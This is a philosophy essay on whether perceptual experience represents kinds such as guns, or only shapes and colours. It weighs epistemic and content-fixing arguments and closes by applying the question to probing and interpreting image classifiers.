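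The green gun does show that Werner's premise needs rewording. A belief that something isn't a gun is still a belief about the property of being a gun, and a belief that blue is like purple is a belief about purple. The premise should cover only beliefs that attribute the property to something the person sees. The reworded premise requires only that the experience and the belief attribute a property in common, so it can be true even if Helton and Nanay are right to doubt that perceptions and beliefs ever have exactly the same content. They doubt this partly because beliefs leave out so much detail. Your belief that there is an apple in front of you is true whether the apple is red or green, but your experience of a red apple isn't accurate if the apple is green.

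### Reliable correlation

None of these examples is a belief about what kind of thing someone is looking at. If conservatives say that an experience immediately justifies such a belief without representing the kind, they need to explain where the justification comes from.

Simple reliabilism holds that if your experience reliably correlates with *p* being true, it gives you immediate justification to believe that *p*. The experiences you have when you see tigers in good conditions usually occur when there is a tiger. So, on this view, they justify you in believing that there is a tiger, even if they represent only a striped shape.

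Silins objects that experiences also correlate reliably with brain states, but your experience of a tiger doesn't immediately justify any belief about which brain state you are in. He makes a similar point against liberals who say that reliable correlation also gives experiences their content, so that an experience that justifies a belief about tigers in this way must represent tigers too. Experiences correlate with many properties of light and of the brain without representing them. A liberal might still insist that the relevant process, properly described, always involves matching content, but Silins thinks this would be ad hoc without further argument.

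A more careful reliabilist could require a reliable process that leads from the experience to the belief. People who see tigers form beliefs about tigers, and they are usually right, whereas hardly anyone responds to a tiger by forming a belief about their own neurons. On this view, someone who did so reliably, perhaps because of surgery, would have justified beliefs about their neurons, and many philosophers won't accept that. But conservatives don't have to prove that reliabilism is true. If it might be true, liberals need an argument that immediate justification requires matching content.

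### Recognising a cardinal

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John McDowell and Bill Brewer defended in the 1990s the principle that an experience justifies a belief only if the two have the same content. This principle is much like Belief to Experience. It implies that if you can know without inference that a bird is a cardinal, your experience represents it as a cardinal. McDowell gives this up in a 2009 passage that Silins quotes. He now thinks that his experience makes the bird visually present to him, and that his capacity to recognise cardinals enables him to know what it is. The concept of a cardinal needn't figure in the experience.

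Millar's account of recognition without inference has the same consequence. Silins points out that, on this account, your capacity to pick out apples by their look could justify you in believing that something is an apple, whether or not your experience represents it as one.

Feeney (2019), in *A defense of liberalism in the epistemology of perception*, likewise appeals to recognitional competence to explain how people can have immediate justification for beliefs such as "that's an avocado". By "liberalism" she means that perception can immediately justify beliefs about the external world, not that it represents kinds. She argues that there are "mismatch cases", in which people have immediate perceptual justification for a belief even though their experience lacks the belief's content. One could explain these cases by loosening the required relation between evidence and belief, but Feeney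 prefers to explain them by competences or methods that don't involve inference.

Silins doubts that anyone has adequately explained what a recognitional capacity is. If your capacity to recognise lemons is just the ability to judge reliably whether lemons are present, the account is only a version of reliabilism. If it is something more, we might expect a brain in a vat to have it in some sense, since a computer could give the brain experiences just like yours. But the brain's judgements about lemons wouldn't be reliable, and Silins finds it unclear what else its capacity would be.

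Silins also rejects Millar's requirement that most things with the relevant appearance belong to the kind in question. Suppose Silins disguises himself as Michelle Obama and sneaks into a party she is attending. Only one of the two people there who look like her is her, but he can still recognise her because he is in no danger of confusing her with himself. He suggests asking instead whether the perceiver might easily make a mistake. By that test, you might know by sight that something was a gun in a police station but not in a shop full of replicas. Your experience could represent the same things in both places, so differences in what people can know by sight needn't reflect differences in content.

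A footnote in Silins's paper contains the objection that should worry conservatives most. If the right kind of expertise changes what experiences represent, then learning to recognise lemons might be enough to make your experience represent them as lemons. The capacity to recognise them would then explain how experience comes to have high-level content, not how we can do without it.

This may be true, but the capacity could instead operate only after the experience. When you learn to recognise cardinals, your experience of them might stay the same while you become able to respond to it with a justified belief. This is the same dispute as the one about Siegel's pine trees, and liberals can't assume their side of it in an argument meant to show that experience represents kinds.

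### Why the experience justifies this belief

Liberals can reply that matching content explains why an experience justifies one belief rather than another, and that other accounts don't. If your glimpse justified you in believing that the stranger was holding a gun, there should be some reason why it didn't instead justify you in believing that he was holding a banjo. If the glimpse represented a gun, the reason is obvious. Silins, setting out the case for a view he later rejects, asks why an experience should immediately justify you in attributing one property rather than another if you aren't aware of that property in having the experience.

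Conservatives can answer that you used a capacity to recognise guns, which you acquired by seeing guns. This also explains why your glimpse wouldn't have justified the same belief in someone who had never learned about guns. Liberals may then ask why using the capacity should justify your belief rather than only cause it. A reliabilist can say that it does so because the capacity usually produces true beliefs. But Smithies thinks that his super-blindsighter's accurate beliefs aren't justified, and people who agree with him will want more than reliability. Conservatives could point out that you, unlike her, consciously see the object. A liberal will ask how consciously seeing only a dark shape gives you a reason to believe that it's a gun without further information.

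Explaining justification by matching content has its own difficulty, because a tiger and its duplicate on Twin Earth can produce experiences with the same phenomenal character. In an earlier paper, Silins sketches a view that liberals might use to deal with this, on which a reddish experience has a phenomenal content along the lines of "whatever typically causes reddish experiences". In our world that is redness, so the experience also represents redness, as an indirect content. The justification can still be immediate because it doesn't require a belief about what causes your experiences.

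Silins applies this view to colours and to particular objects, but a liberal could extend it to kinds. Ann's experience would represent tigers because tigers typically cause experiences like hers, and Twin Ann's would represent the lookalikes. That would explain how experiences with the same phenomenal character could immediately justify different beliefs about kinds. But it wouldn't show that either experience represents a kind. The animals' striped look also typically causes such experiences, so conservatives can say that both experiences represent only that look.

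### Taking an experience at face value

Liberals could instead restrict the principle to beliefs formed by taking experience at face value. On this version, if an experience gives you immediate justification for a belief you form in this way, it represents what you believe. This deals with the earlier counterexamples without a vague "other things being equal" clause, because none of them involves simply taking your experience at face value. You learn by introspection that you are having an experience, by comparison that blue is like purple, and by inference that the cup isn't green. When you are unsure whether there are ten dots or eleven, you are estimating.

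Whether the restricted principle supports liberalism depends on what "at face value" means. In Silins's earlier paper, you take an experience at face value when you endorse its content. The principle is then trivially true, because if you endorse an experience's content, the experience must have that content. Applying it to the stranger would first require showing that you came to believe there was a gun by endorsing what your glimpse represented, and that would assume that your glimpse represented a gun.

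A liberal could avoid the circle by defining "taking an experience at face value" without mentioning content, for example as forming a belief in response to the experience without reflection, inference or reliance on background beliefs. The principle is then no longer trivial, but if McDowell's account is right, his cardinal is a counterexample, since he recognises the bird without any of these.

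It would also be hard to tell when a belief met this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fashionista who sees a droopy bag in a cheap mall and believes, without conscious reflection, that it is a fake Louis Vuitton. She may be relying unconsciously on beliefs about the real bags. If she is, the principle doesn't apply, even if her belief seems immediate.

The liberal might add that taking an experience at face value excludes using a recognitional capacity. This would rule out the cardinal, but also guns, pines and combs, because people have to learn to recognise them. The liberal could keep these examples by saying that the capacity has already shaped the experience by the time you form the belief, but conservatives deny this.

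The restricted principle therefore can't establish liberalism against conservatives who accept reliabilism or McDowell's account of recognition. Werner's "other things being equal" clause has the same problem, because a recognitional capacity could also explain why your glimpse justified the belief about the gun. The principle might still provide some evidence for liberalism if matching content is the better explanation. It would be more useful for high-level properties that people can perceive without having learned to recognise them, which may include causation but don't include being a gun.

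Conservatives who reject both alternatives are in a more difficult position. Phenomenal conservatives, for example, think that experiences justify beliefs by making things seem to be so. Feeney argues that they have trouble with mismatch cases because their view ties what an experience justifies closely to its content. If they think that experience represents only colours and shapes, they can say that a glimpse immediately justifies believing there is a gun only if they follow Reiland and attribute the high-level content to a seeming separate from the experience. Otherwise, they should say that the justification depends on background beliefs about what guns look like, as Silins suggested it might for the plate of nachos.

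## Whether justification fixes content

A principle can link what experiences justify with what they represent without implying that either depends on the other. Werner's principle is an example, since the abstract of *An Epistemic Argument for Liberalism about Perceptual Content* doesn't claim that experiences represent properties because they justify beliefs about them. Ninan (2016), in *Aboutness and Justification*, illustrates this with Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates. Necessarily, one exists if and only if the other does, but that doesn't settle which exists because of the other. So even if all the counterexamples failed and experiences represented exactly what they immediately justify, their power to justify might not be the source of their content.

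The justification-based account says that what an experience can justify fixes what it represents. On this account, your glimpse of the stranger's hand represents a gun because it can justify you in believing that there is one. The nearest thing to a worked-out version is the theory about beliefs in Dickie's *Fixing Reference* (2015), which ties what a body of beliefs is about to how the person justifies them.

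### Beliefs about a grapefruit

Suppose you watch a grapefruit roll along a table and think "That is round," "It's rolling," and "It's about to fall." You can have these beliefs about the grapefruit because you see it, and Dickie asks how seeing it makes them possible. John Searle thought that seeing the grapefruit supplies a description that fits it, "the cause of these experiences". Gareth Evans thought that seeing it puts you in a position to discover where it is and what kind of thing it is. Dickie thinks that seeing it gives you a way of justifying beliefs that converges on the grapefruit. If you form beliefs this way, you will be unlucky if they don't match the grapefruit, and not merely lucky if they do. Neither is true of a lemon in the next room, even if the lemon happens to be round too.

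In *The Theory of Reference is Retro-chic*, a blog post about the book, Dickie compares this with pointing a telescope at a star. Dust on the mirror might spoil the image, but unless something like that goes wrong, the image will match the star. Dickie calls the corresponding relation between beliefs and an object "cognitive focus". Slightly simplified, her principle is:

> A body of beliefs is about an object if and only if, for any property F, the right sort of justification for believing "that is F" rules out every rationally relevant circumstance in which the object is not F.

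Pepp explains the technical terms in *Is Dickie's Account of Aboutness-Fixing Explanatory?* Justification is of the right sort if it makes the belief rational and comes from the source you treat as overriding for beliefs of that type. For your belief about the grapefruit, that source is vision, since you would normally trust your eyes over someone who told you it was a cube. The rationally relevant circumstances are those that your way of forming the belief must rule out for the belief to be rational.

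One half of the principle follows from two assumptions about truth:

1. Your belief "that is round" is about the grapefruit.
2. Such a belief is true if and only if the object it is about is round.
3. So your belief is true if and only if the grapefruit is round.
4. If a belief is justified, you will be unlucky if it isn't true.
5. So if your belief is justified, you will be unlucky if the grapefruit isn't round.

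Dickie also has to show that justification can't converge on an object your beliefs aren't about. As Pepp reports the argument, only a perfect lookalike in a causally isolated part of the universe could match your beliefs as reliably as the grapefruit does. But you could form the same beliefs in the same way if no such lookalike existed, so your justification doesn't rule out mistakes about it.

Dickie also has to say why beliefs formed by looking are justified at all. In *The mind needs to think about things outside itself*, Dickie (2017) compares forming these beliefs to Robin Hood shooting at a target. His intention to hit the target gives him a reason to draw his bow, and because he is skilled, he usually hits it. Dickie thinks that the mind similarly needs to think about things outside itself, that this need guides us when we form beliefs about what we see, and that we usually succeed.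 A reason to do something isn't a reason to believe something, but Dickie argues that the need still provides justification for belief, because granting this lets us explain why the resulting beliefs tend to be true. Pepp suspects that one could give the same kind of argument without mentioning the need.

### From objects to kinds

Dickie's principle is meant to explain why your belief is about the grapefruit, but not why it is about being round. Heck points out in *Cognitive Hunger* that Dickie takes for granted what people's concepts of properties represent. Dickie also starts from beliefs, whereas the justification-based account is about the perceptual states that justify them. To extend her principle to seeing guns, we would have to keep the object fixed and ask about the property. Your glimpse might then represent the property of being a gun if you would be unlucky for the object not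 to be a gun when you rely on the glimpse to form a belief.

This works well in some cases. Ann would be unlucky if the animal in front of her weren't a tiger, and Twin Ann would be unlucky if hers weren't one of the lookalikes, so their perceptual states would represent different species.

It might also allow people to think about a kind while having false beliefs about what defines it. Heck describes how historians used the name "Geraint the Blue Bard" for whoever wrote certain medieval Welsh songs, and later discovered that Edward Williams had forged them. They didn't conclude that Geraint was Williams. Dickie infers that such a name doesn't automatically refer to whoever fits the description. Heck compares this with Putnam's observation that the description people first use to pick out a natural kind can turn out to be false of it.

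However, the extension has a problem that the original doesn't. Your beliefs about the grapefruit single it out because nothing else nearby is round, rolling and about to fall, but nothing comparable singles out the property of being a gun. You would be unlucky if the thing you took for a gun weren't a gun, but you would be at least as unlucky if it didn't even have the shape of one. So we can't use the principle to decide whether your glimpse represents the kind or only the shape. A liberal could point out that the belief you form is about guns, not shapes. Conservatives agree, but they think part of its justification comes from what you already know about guns.

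### Whether the explanation is circular

Ninan's main objection to Dickie is that her explanation leads back to where it started. Applied to your belief that the grapefruit is round, it goes like this:

1. The belief is about the grapefruit because any justification for it has to rule out the relevant circumstances in which the grapefruit isn't round.
2. It has to rule these out because the belief would be false in them.
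3. The belief would be false in them because it is about the grapefruit.

Ninan considers replacing the last step with the claim that the belief would be false in those circumstances because of its content, where something other than aboutness explains the content. But then we could say directly that the belief is about the grapefruit because of its content, and justification would play no part in the explanation.

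Dickie accepts that aboutness and justification help to explain each other, but denies that this circle is vicious. In *A virtuous circle*, she treats a tendency towards truth as a condition that a belief's good standing must meet to count as justification, not as an explanation of what justification is. Ninan doubts that she has shown that beliefs are about the objects they match. He argues that if he painted a dog and the painting happened to look just like Rover, a dog he had never met, he wouldn't have got Rover's features right, because he wasn't painting Rover.

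Pepp thinks that Dickie can answer this. We can ask whether, if your beliefs were about the grapefruit, the way you formed them would rule out everything it needed to. If it would, the principle implies that they are about the grapefruit, so we don't have to assume this in advance. But Pepp doubts that the argument explains what makes them about the grapefruit. It might only establish that they are, just as we can deduce that Socrates exists from the existence of the set that contains him.

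For perception the objection is more serious, because philosophers usually explain what an experience justifies by what it represents. In *The Epistemology of Perception*, Siegel and Silins assume that an experience's contents determine at least some of the propositions it is a good candidate for justifying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Davidson and the McDowell of the 1990s agreed that experiences can justify beliefs about our surroundings only if they have contents that can be true or false. Davidson concluded that experiences don't justify such beliefs, while McDowell concluded that experiences do have such contents. If your glimpse could justify your belief only because it represented a gun, then its representing a gun can't depend on its power to justify that belief.

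Defenders of the justification-based account could instead explain this power as reliabilists do, by saying that your glimpse justifies your belief because people who form beliefs about guns in this way are usually right. This avoids the circle, provided that your belief doesn't get its content from the glimpse. But if reliability explains what the glimpse justifies, and what it justifies explains what it represents, then reliability alone might explain what it represents, and justification would again seem unnecessary. Defenders could answer that we need justification to identify which reliable connections fix content, since experiences also correlate with brain states but don't immediately justify beliefs about them. A reliabilist would then have to explain, without mentioning content, why one correlation justifies beliefs and the other doesn't.

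### Perceptual knowledge without content

Roessler, in *Perceptual Experience and Perceptual Knowledge*, thinks the usual explanation is wrong even for ordinary knowledge. If someone asks how Galileo knew about Jupiter's moons, a good answer is that he saw them. Roessler takes such answers to explain knowledge by the things a person experiences, not by the content of the experience. He doesn't deny that experiences have content, only that this content helps explain how people know things by perceiving them.

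He argues for this by asking what reason an experience could give you for believing that something is red. Roessler thinks the reason isn't the experience itself, just as your reason for expecting rain in Berkeley next January is that it has always rained there in January, not your belief that it has. If your reason were instead that the thing looks red, you would be inferring its colour from a belief about its look, because your experience represents it as red, not as looking red.

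The remaining option is that your reason is the fact that the thing is red, which your experience reveals to you. If you then suspected that the lighting was odd, you couldn't weigh this reason against your suspicion, because you would already have decided that the thing was red by accepting the reason.

Phenomenal conservatives will resist the first step, since they can say that an experience makes a belief reasonable without being a fact that the person reasons from, so the comparison with rain doesn't apply. Roessler himself proposes that seeing a lemon and its colour enables you to see that the lemon is yellow, if you pay attention. He contrasts this with people who can tell a chick's sex although it makes no difference to their visual experience. They judge correctly, but he wouldn't say they see that the chick is female. He allows that something's being a lemon may affect your experience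 only if you can recognise lemons, but denies that your experience must therefore represent it as a lemon.

If Roessler is right, the circularity objection has a false premise, because experiences don't provide knowledge by representing things. But his view doesn't help the justification-based account, because he also denies that experiences supply reasons for the beliefs we ordinarily form by looking. Experiences would then have no power to justify those beliefs, so they couldn't get their content from that power.

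### Justification that varies

What an experience can justify depends on what else you believe. Knowing how vision works lets you use an experience of red to justify a belief about cones, and learning about the Müller-Lyer illusion removes your justification for believing that the lines are unequal. But neither piece of knowledge seems to change what your experience represents.

A defender of the account can respond to these examples by restricting it to the immediate justification an experience would provide if the person had no evidence against it. That doesn't help with Siegel's example of Jill, who has no evidence that fear is making Jack look angry to her. If the fear still stops her experience from providing any justification, the account implies that her experience doesn't represent Jack as angry. But then her experience doesn't misrepresent him, even though the example was supposed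 to be one in which fear distorts how someone looks.

The account's results also depend on which theory of justification is true. If Wright and Cohen are right that experiences never immediately justify beliefs about our surroundings, the account implies that no experience represents anything about our surroundings. That is hard to believe, since Wright and Cohen claim only that experience needs help from other information to justify believing what it represents.

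Howell (2014), in *Epistemic internalism and perceptual content*, connects theories of justification to theories of content in a different way. Suppose a demon gives someone an experience just like the one you have when you hold a glass of beer. Simple reliabilism implies that she isn't justified in believing that she is holding a beer, because the demon has made her perception unreliable. Internalists, who think that what justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer, object that everything seems the same to her as it does to you. Howell points out that "seems the same" is ambiguous, since the victim's experience might have the same phenomenal character as yours without having the same content. To rule this out, he argues, internalists must hold that phenomenal character guarantees content.

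Combining the justification-based account with simple reliabilism gives a stranger result. The victim's experience doesn't justify her in believing that there is a beer, so it doesn't represent one. The experience therefore isn't inaccurate about the beer, and the demon has given her a false belief about beer without giving her an illusion of it.

Defenders can fairly reply that disagreement about justification doesn't make content vary, since at most one of these theories is true. They could also say that an experience represents whatever experiences of its type can justify in normal conditions, without demons or distorting fears. Jill's experience would then represent anger, and the victim's would represent a beer. But they would have to say what makes conditions normal. If they said that normal conditions are the ones in which the perceptual system evolved or learned to do its job, content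 would depend largely on the system's function, when they wanted it to depend on justification.

### Infants and animals

If a perceptual state gets its content from the beliefs it can justify, creatures without beliefs can't have perceptual states with content. Two-month-old infants show some sensitivity to the difference between animals and objects, but it is much less clear that they have justified beliefs about it. It is even less clear that bees have justified beliefs. Roessler mentions evidence that colour can help young children pick out objects before they have concepts of colours. A child without the concept of red can't believe that something is red, so if the justification-based account is true, it is hard to see how her experience could represent it as red. Roessler could accept that it doesn't, because he doesn't think that seeing a colour in this basic way involves representing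 it. This will be harder to accept for anyone who thinks that adults' experiences represent colours.

A defender could appeal to Siegel and Silins's distinction between having justification for a proposition and justifiably believing it. Perhaps the child's experience gives her a reason to believe that something is red that she can't use until she has the concept. This is coherent, but the defender must then explain why she has a reason to believe that proposition in particular. The obvious explanation is that her experience already represents the thing as red, which the defender can't say.

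Heck raises a related problem for Dickie, who describes the mind's need to represent things as a kind of hunger for something to think about. Heck suspects that most people who have ever lived lacked the leisure to feel such a need, and finds it odd to attribute it to apes, though some apes may well be able to think about particular objects. In a comment on her post, Dickie says that the need is non-conceptual, so a creature can act on it without being able to grasp what would satisfy it. That makes the need easier to attribute to animals, but her theory still applies only to those that form beliefs.

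Heck suggests that the need to represent things arises from more basic needs. An animal that leaves its young to find food must be able to get home, and it will do better next time if it remembers where the food was. According to Heck, Dickie worries that content would then explain only why animals' brains developed as they did, not what the animals do now. Dretske, whose work prompts the worry, discussed a drinks machine. A coin's shape and weight make the machine release a can, while its value as money explains only why the machine responds to things of that shape and weight. Heck replies that we can ask what gives a state its content without first deciding whether the content helps to cause behaviour. That seems right, and it leaves open that basic needs give perceptual states their content even in creatures without justified beliefs.

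### Causes, functions and phenomenal character

Causal tracking theories don't require beliefs either. On a simple version that Siegel and Silins mention, a state represents redness if red things tend to cause it. Hill (2022), in *Perceptual Experience*, explains why causal connections alone don't settle what someone perceives. When you look at an apple tree, both the tree and the images it projects onto your retinas cause your perceptual state, but you see only the tree. Appealing to probability doesn't help, because given your state, both the tree and the images are likely to be present. Hill also argues that theories that appeal only to the information a state carries can't explain how perception could be inaccurate.

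The disjunction problem is a similar difficulty about error. Suppose guns cause a certain perceptual state in you, and so do good replicas. If the state represents whatever tends to cause it, it represents that something is a gun or a replica, so it is accurate when you see a replica. If bottles in the dark sometimes cause it too, we can add them to what the state represents, and then you could never misperceive anything.

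Tracking theorists might say that a perceptual state represents only what causes it in good viewing conditions. This excludes a bottle that looks like a gun only in poor light, but not a replica that looks like a gun in any light. They might instead say that replicas cause the state only because guns do, whereas guns would cause it even if there were no replicas. But guns cause it only because of how they look, so the same reasoning suggests that the state represents the look and not the kind.

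The justification-based account has a disjunction problem of its own. If your glimpse makes it 90% likely that the object is a gun, it makes it at least 90% likely that the object is a gun or a replica, so it supports the disjunction at least as well. A defender can say that you would have to infer the disjunction from your belief that the object is a gun, so your justification for the disjunction would not be immediate. A conservative will reply that you also need background knowledge to get from the object's shape to the belief that it is a gun.

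Teleosemantic theories, including the one Hill defends, allow for error by appealing to functions. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood. Similarly, a perceptual state might have the function of indicating guns even when no gun is present. People didn't evolve to detect guns, but learning could produce this function if a person kept responding to things in a certain way because that response correctly sorted guns from other objects. This approach applies easily to infants and bees.

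It is hard to say exactly what the function is. You picked out guns by their look, and nearly everything you learned from was a gun with that look, so the function could be to pick out guns or to pick out things with that look. Another problem arises if functions depend on history. A physical duplicate of you that suddenly came into existence would have no history, so its perceptual states would represent nothing, though it would presumably have experiences like yours.

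Philosophers who ground content in phenomenal character can say that the duplicate's experiences represent things just as yours do. Howell distinguishes two views of this sort. On the weaker view, an experience's phenomenal character gives it content only with help from something else, probably causal connections, just as the word "dog" represents dogs only because of how people use it. We then again have to say which connections matter. On the stronger view, phenomenal character is enough, but Howell notes that it is hard to see why a quality presumably in someone's head should by itself depict anything outside it. He also argues that the stronger view leads to an error theory of perception. A theory of David Chalmers's illustrates how that could happen. It says that experiences have a layer of content that attributes "perfect" properties, which exactly mirror phenomenal character but which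 things in our world mostly lack.

Suppose that you see a replica that looks exactly like a real gun, and that you learned to recognise guns from real ones. The theories give these verdicts:

| Theory | Is your experience accurate? | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Justification-based | No, if it can immediately justify believing that the object is a gun | The justification may also need beliefs about what guns look like |
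| Causal tracking | Yes, on the simple version | There may be a principled way to exclude replicas from the causes that fix content |
| Teleosemantic | No, if the state's function is to indicate guns | Its function may be only to indicate things that look like guns |
| Phenomenal character | Probably yes, since someone who grew up among replicas could have the same experience without misperceiving them | Phenomenal character may guarantee that the experience represents a gun |

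Suppose someone grew up on a film set and learned to recognise guns only from replicas, without realising that they were replicas. When she sees another replica, a teleosemantic theory can count her experience as accurate, because she learned to respond this way to replicas. If phenomenal character fixes content, her experience represents whatever yours does. We can't apply the justification-based account until we choose a theory of justification. An internalist can say that she has as much reason as you do to believe the object is a gun, so her experience misrepresents it as a gun. Simple reliabilism implies that her experience doesn't justify that belief, because beliefs she forms in this way are usually false, and so her experience doesn't represent the object as a gun.

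## What trained vision systems represent when they sort things by kind

Researchers can often find out everything a trained vision system has learned from, and precisely alter one of its states to see what happens. With a person's visual system, they can seldom do the first and can't do the second. This makes networks a good place to try out the distinction between representing guns and representing things that look like guns, though a result about a network wouldn't show that human perception works the same way.

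An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers giving the colour of each pixel. Each layer of the network combines the numbers it receives, using weights set during training, and passes a new list of numbers to the next layer. These lists are the network's internal states. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain that early layers may respond to edges, and later ones to parts of objects. The last layer gives each label a score, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score. Vision-language models, such as OpenAI's CLIP, connect pictures with text. CLIP turns a picture into one list of numbers and a phrase into another, so you can label a picture by checking whether its list is closer to the one for "a photo of a gun" or "a photo of a drill". Other systems pass the picture's list to a language model, which writes a sentence.

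If a classifier correctly labels a picture "gun", its internal states may represent guns, or only a pattern of shape and texture that usually goes with them. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, raise the same question about cats and cat-shaped things. They also warn that researchers use "feature" both for a part of the network, such as a single unit, and for the property it represents. So finding a "gun feature", meaning a unit that responds to pictures of guns, doesn't by itself show that the unit represents anything as a gun.

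### Decoding a category

Engineers call almost any internal state of a network a "representation", but philosophers usually want something stricter. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Harding proposed three criteria. A pattern of internal states represents a property if the states carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform a task, and a state could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition. She wrote them for language models, but they apply just as well to vision systems.

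Suppose Z is whether a picture shows a gun, and h is the network's state at some layer. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is how uncertain Z is before you know the state, and H(Z | h) is how uncertain it is, on average, once you do. To estimate this, researchers train a "probe", a separate classifier that receives the network's internal states and learns to predict whether each picture shows a gun. They then test it on states produced by new pictures. If half the pictures show guns, H(Z) is 1 bit. If the probe's average loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the truth, is 0.2 bits, the states carry at least 0.8 bits of information about guns.

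*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if representing something just means carrying information about it, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. But carrying information is very easy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, a language model's internal states carry exactly as much information about a sentence's linguistic properties as the sentence itself does. Similarly, no layer of an image classifier can carry more information about guns than the input pixels do. A powerful enough probe could therefore succeed by learning to recognise guns itself.

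For this reason Harding counts only probes that are plausible stand-ins for the way later layers read the state. She suggests linear probes, for example, which just add up weighted numbers. Even then, a successful probe shows only that later layers could use the information about guns, not that they do.

### Removing the category and keeping the shape

Harding proposes testing whether a system uses some information by removing it. The experimenter alters the internal state so that probes for one property become less certain, while the results of probes for other properties barely change. If the system then does worse in the expected way, it was using the information. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If removing information about singular and plural makes the two equally likely, that is good evidence that the model was using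 it, but a switch to "was" would not be.

Harding wants to check the other properties because one state carries information about many things. Removing information about singular and plural might also damage information about the sentence's structure, and the model would then fail because of that damage. Comparing the alteration with random ones of the same size helps show how much disturbance to expect.

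This method suggests a network version of Bayne's argument from associative agnosia, which relied on a patient who seemed to see shapes normally but couldn't recognise objects. The experimenter would train some probes to detect guns and others to detect colour, outline and texture, then look for an alteration that made only the gun probes uncertain. If the classifier had given "gun" a high score for a picture, but after the alteration gave similar scores to "gun", "drill" and "hair dryer", that would suggest it had been using category information that the other probes didn't capture.

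Helton objects to Bayne that someone who can copy a drawing may not see how its parts fit together. The same objection would apply here, so the experimenter should add probes for the arrangement of parts. Otherwise, the experimenter couldn't rule out that the alteration removed only what Byrne would call a gun gestalt. A conservative could keep suggesting shape properties that nobody had checked, but probes take little compute to train, so the experimenter could test each suggestion.

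Shape and category can also be too closely connected to separate. If everything in the pictures with a certain detailed shape is a gun, a state that carries full information about shape also carries full information about which things are guns. An experimenter who leaves the shape information in place could therefore remove the category only in the form that simple probes can read. But something similar may have been true of Bayne's patient. His copies were good enough for other people to identify the objects, so his visual system must have carried enough information to identify them, though not in a form he could use. A positive result would show that the network has the category in a separate, usable form, but not whether the category was guns or things that look like guns, because removing either would have the same effect on the label.

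### When a network counts as mistaken

To decide whether an internal state represents guns or things that look like guns, we need to know when it misrepresents something. Suppose a classifier labels a phone "gun". On Harding's account, the state misrepresented the phone if correcting what it indicates about the category, without changing anything else, would improve the label. Her example is a language model that labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, perhaps because an internal state represents "waltzes" as a verb. If altering that state so that probes identify "waltzes" as a noun makes the model more likely to label the sentence grammatical, that supports the explanation.

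A replica gun is harder to deal with in this way than the phone. To correct a state, you need to know the right answer, which Harding takes from the task the researcher specifies. If the task is to match the labels people gave to photographs, and they labelled replicas "gun", a classifier that does the same has made no mistake. But if the task is to find objects that can shoot, the same state misrepresents the replica. Harding makes representation relative to a task so that she can set aside the question of how a network's states could be about the world at all.

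In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) objects that this makes representation too narrow. A map of Toronto helps you get between any two points in the city, so it would be odd to say that it represents the streets only relative to one journey. Yetman also sees no need for the criterion of misrepresentation. You can get lost with an accurate map by holding it the wrong way round, and a map that is right only about the highways works well if you stay on them. So a map's accuracy doesn't by itself explain whether you succeed or fail in using it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds the criterion redundant, though only for its own purposes.

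Yetman's account of representation may be right about what explains behaviour, but it doesn't settle the dispute between liberals and conservatives, which is about accuracy. On Yetman's view, a state represents a thing if it carries information about the thing that the system can exploit, exploiting that information enables the system to behave robustly in relation to the thing, and the state helps to cause that behaviour. A state that leads a classifier to answer "gun" could meet these conditions both for guns and for gun-shaped things, so the conditions don't determine whether the state misrepresents a replica.

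Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain error in terms of the algorithm that a network implements. In their main example, a network receives two pairs of items and has to say whether the same relation holds in both. It could work out whether the items in each pair are the same, then compare the results. Roughly, a network implements this algorithm if some of its internal states correspond to these steps and altering those states changes its answers as the algorithm predicts. In earlier work, Geiger and others found this algorithm in a trained network, though the steps corresponded to patterns across many units rather than to separate groups of units.

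Suppose a network follows the algorithm with one exception. Two different shapes put it into the state it is normally in when the shapes are the same, and it gives the wrong answer. Relative to the original algorithm, this state seems to misrepresent the shapes as the same. But an algorithm that included the exception would fit the network perfectly, and relative to that algorithm the state misrepresents nothing. Geiger and colleagues accept that error depends on having a reason to prefer the algorithm that fits less well, such as its being simpler.

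Simplicity does little to settle whether a network represents guns or only the look of a gun. The rule "answer 'gun' when there is a gun" is about as simple as "answer 'gun' when something has the look of a gun", and the second rule fits better if the network also answers "gun" to replicas. Geiger and colleagues mention another possible reason for choosing one content over another: a larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it. We would have more reason to say that a classifier represents guns if its developers retrained it whenever it labelled a replica "gun".

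The account also faces a triviality problem. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak conditions, every network implements every algorithm for its task if the algorithm's steps can be matched to the network's states in any way at all. Geiger and colleagues reply that only some of these matches help to predict what the network will do with new inputs. If a child who learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces can also compare pairs of arrows, it is reasonable to think that she represents sameness in general. To learn what a classifier represents, researchers similarly need pictures that have some of the usual signs of a kind but lack others.

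### Shape against texture

In 2018, Anish Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern, and an image classifier labelled it a rifle from almost every angle. So a classifier can apply the label "rifle" when nothing in the image is shaped like one. But the researchers designed the pattern to produce that label, so the result is little evidence of how the classifier handles ordinary pictures.

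The next year, Robert Geirhos and colleagues published a more systematic test, using pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a keyboard with the texture of an elephant. Researchers usually score it as follows:

shape bias = *N*(shape) / (*N*(shape) + *N*(texture))

A network's shape bias is the number of pictures it labels by shape, divided by the number it labels by either shape or texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that standard classifiers such as ResNet-50 go by texture on 70–80% of trials, a shape bias of 0.2 to 0.3. People mostly go by shape.

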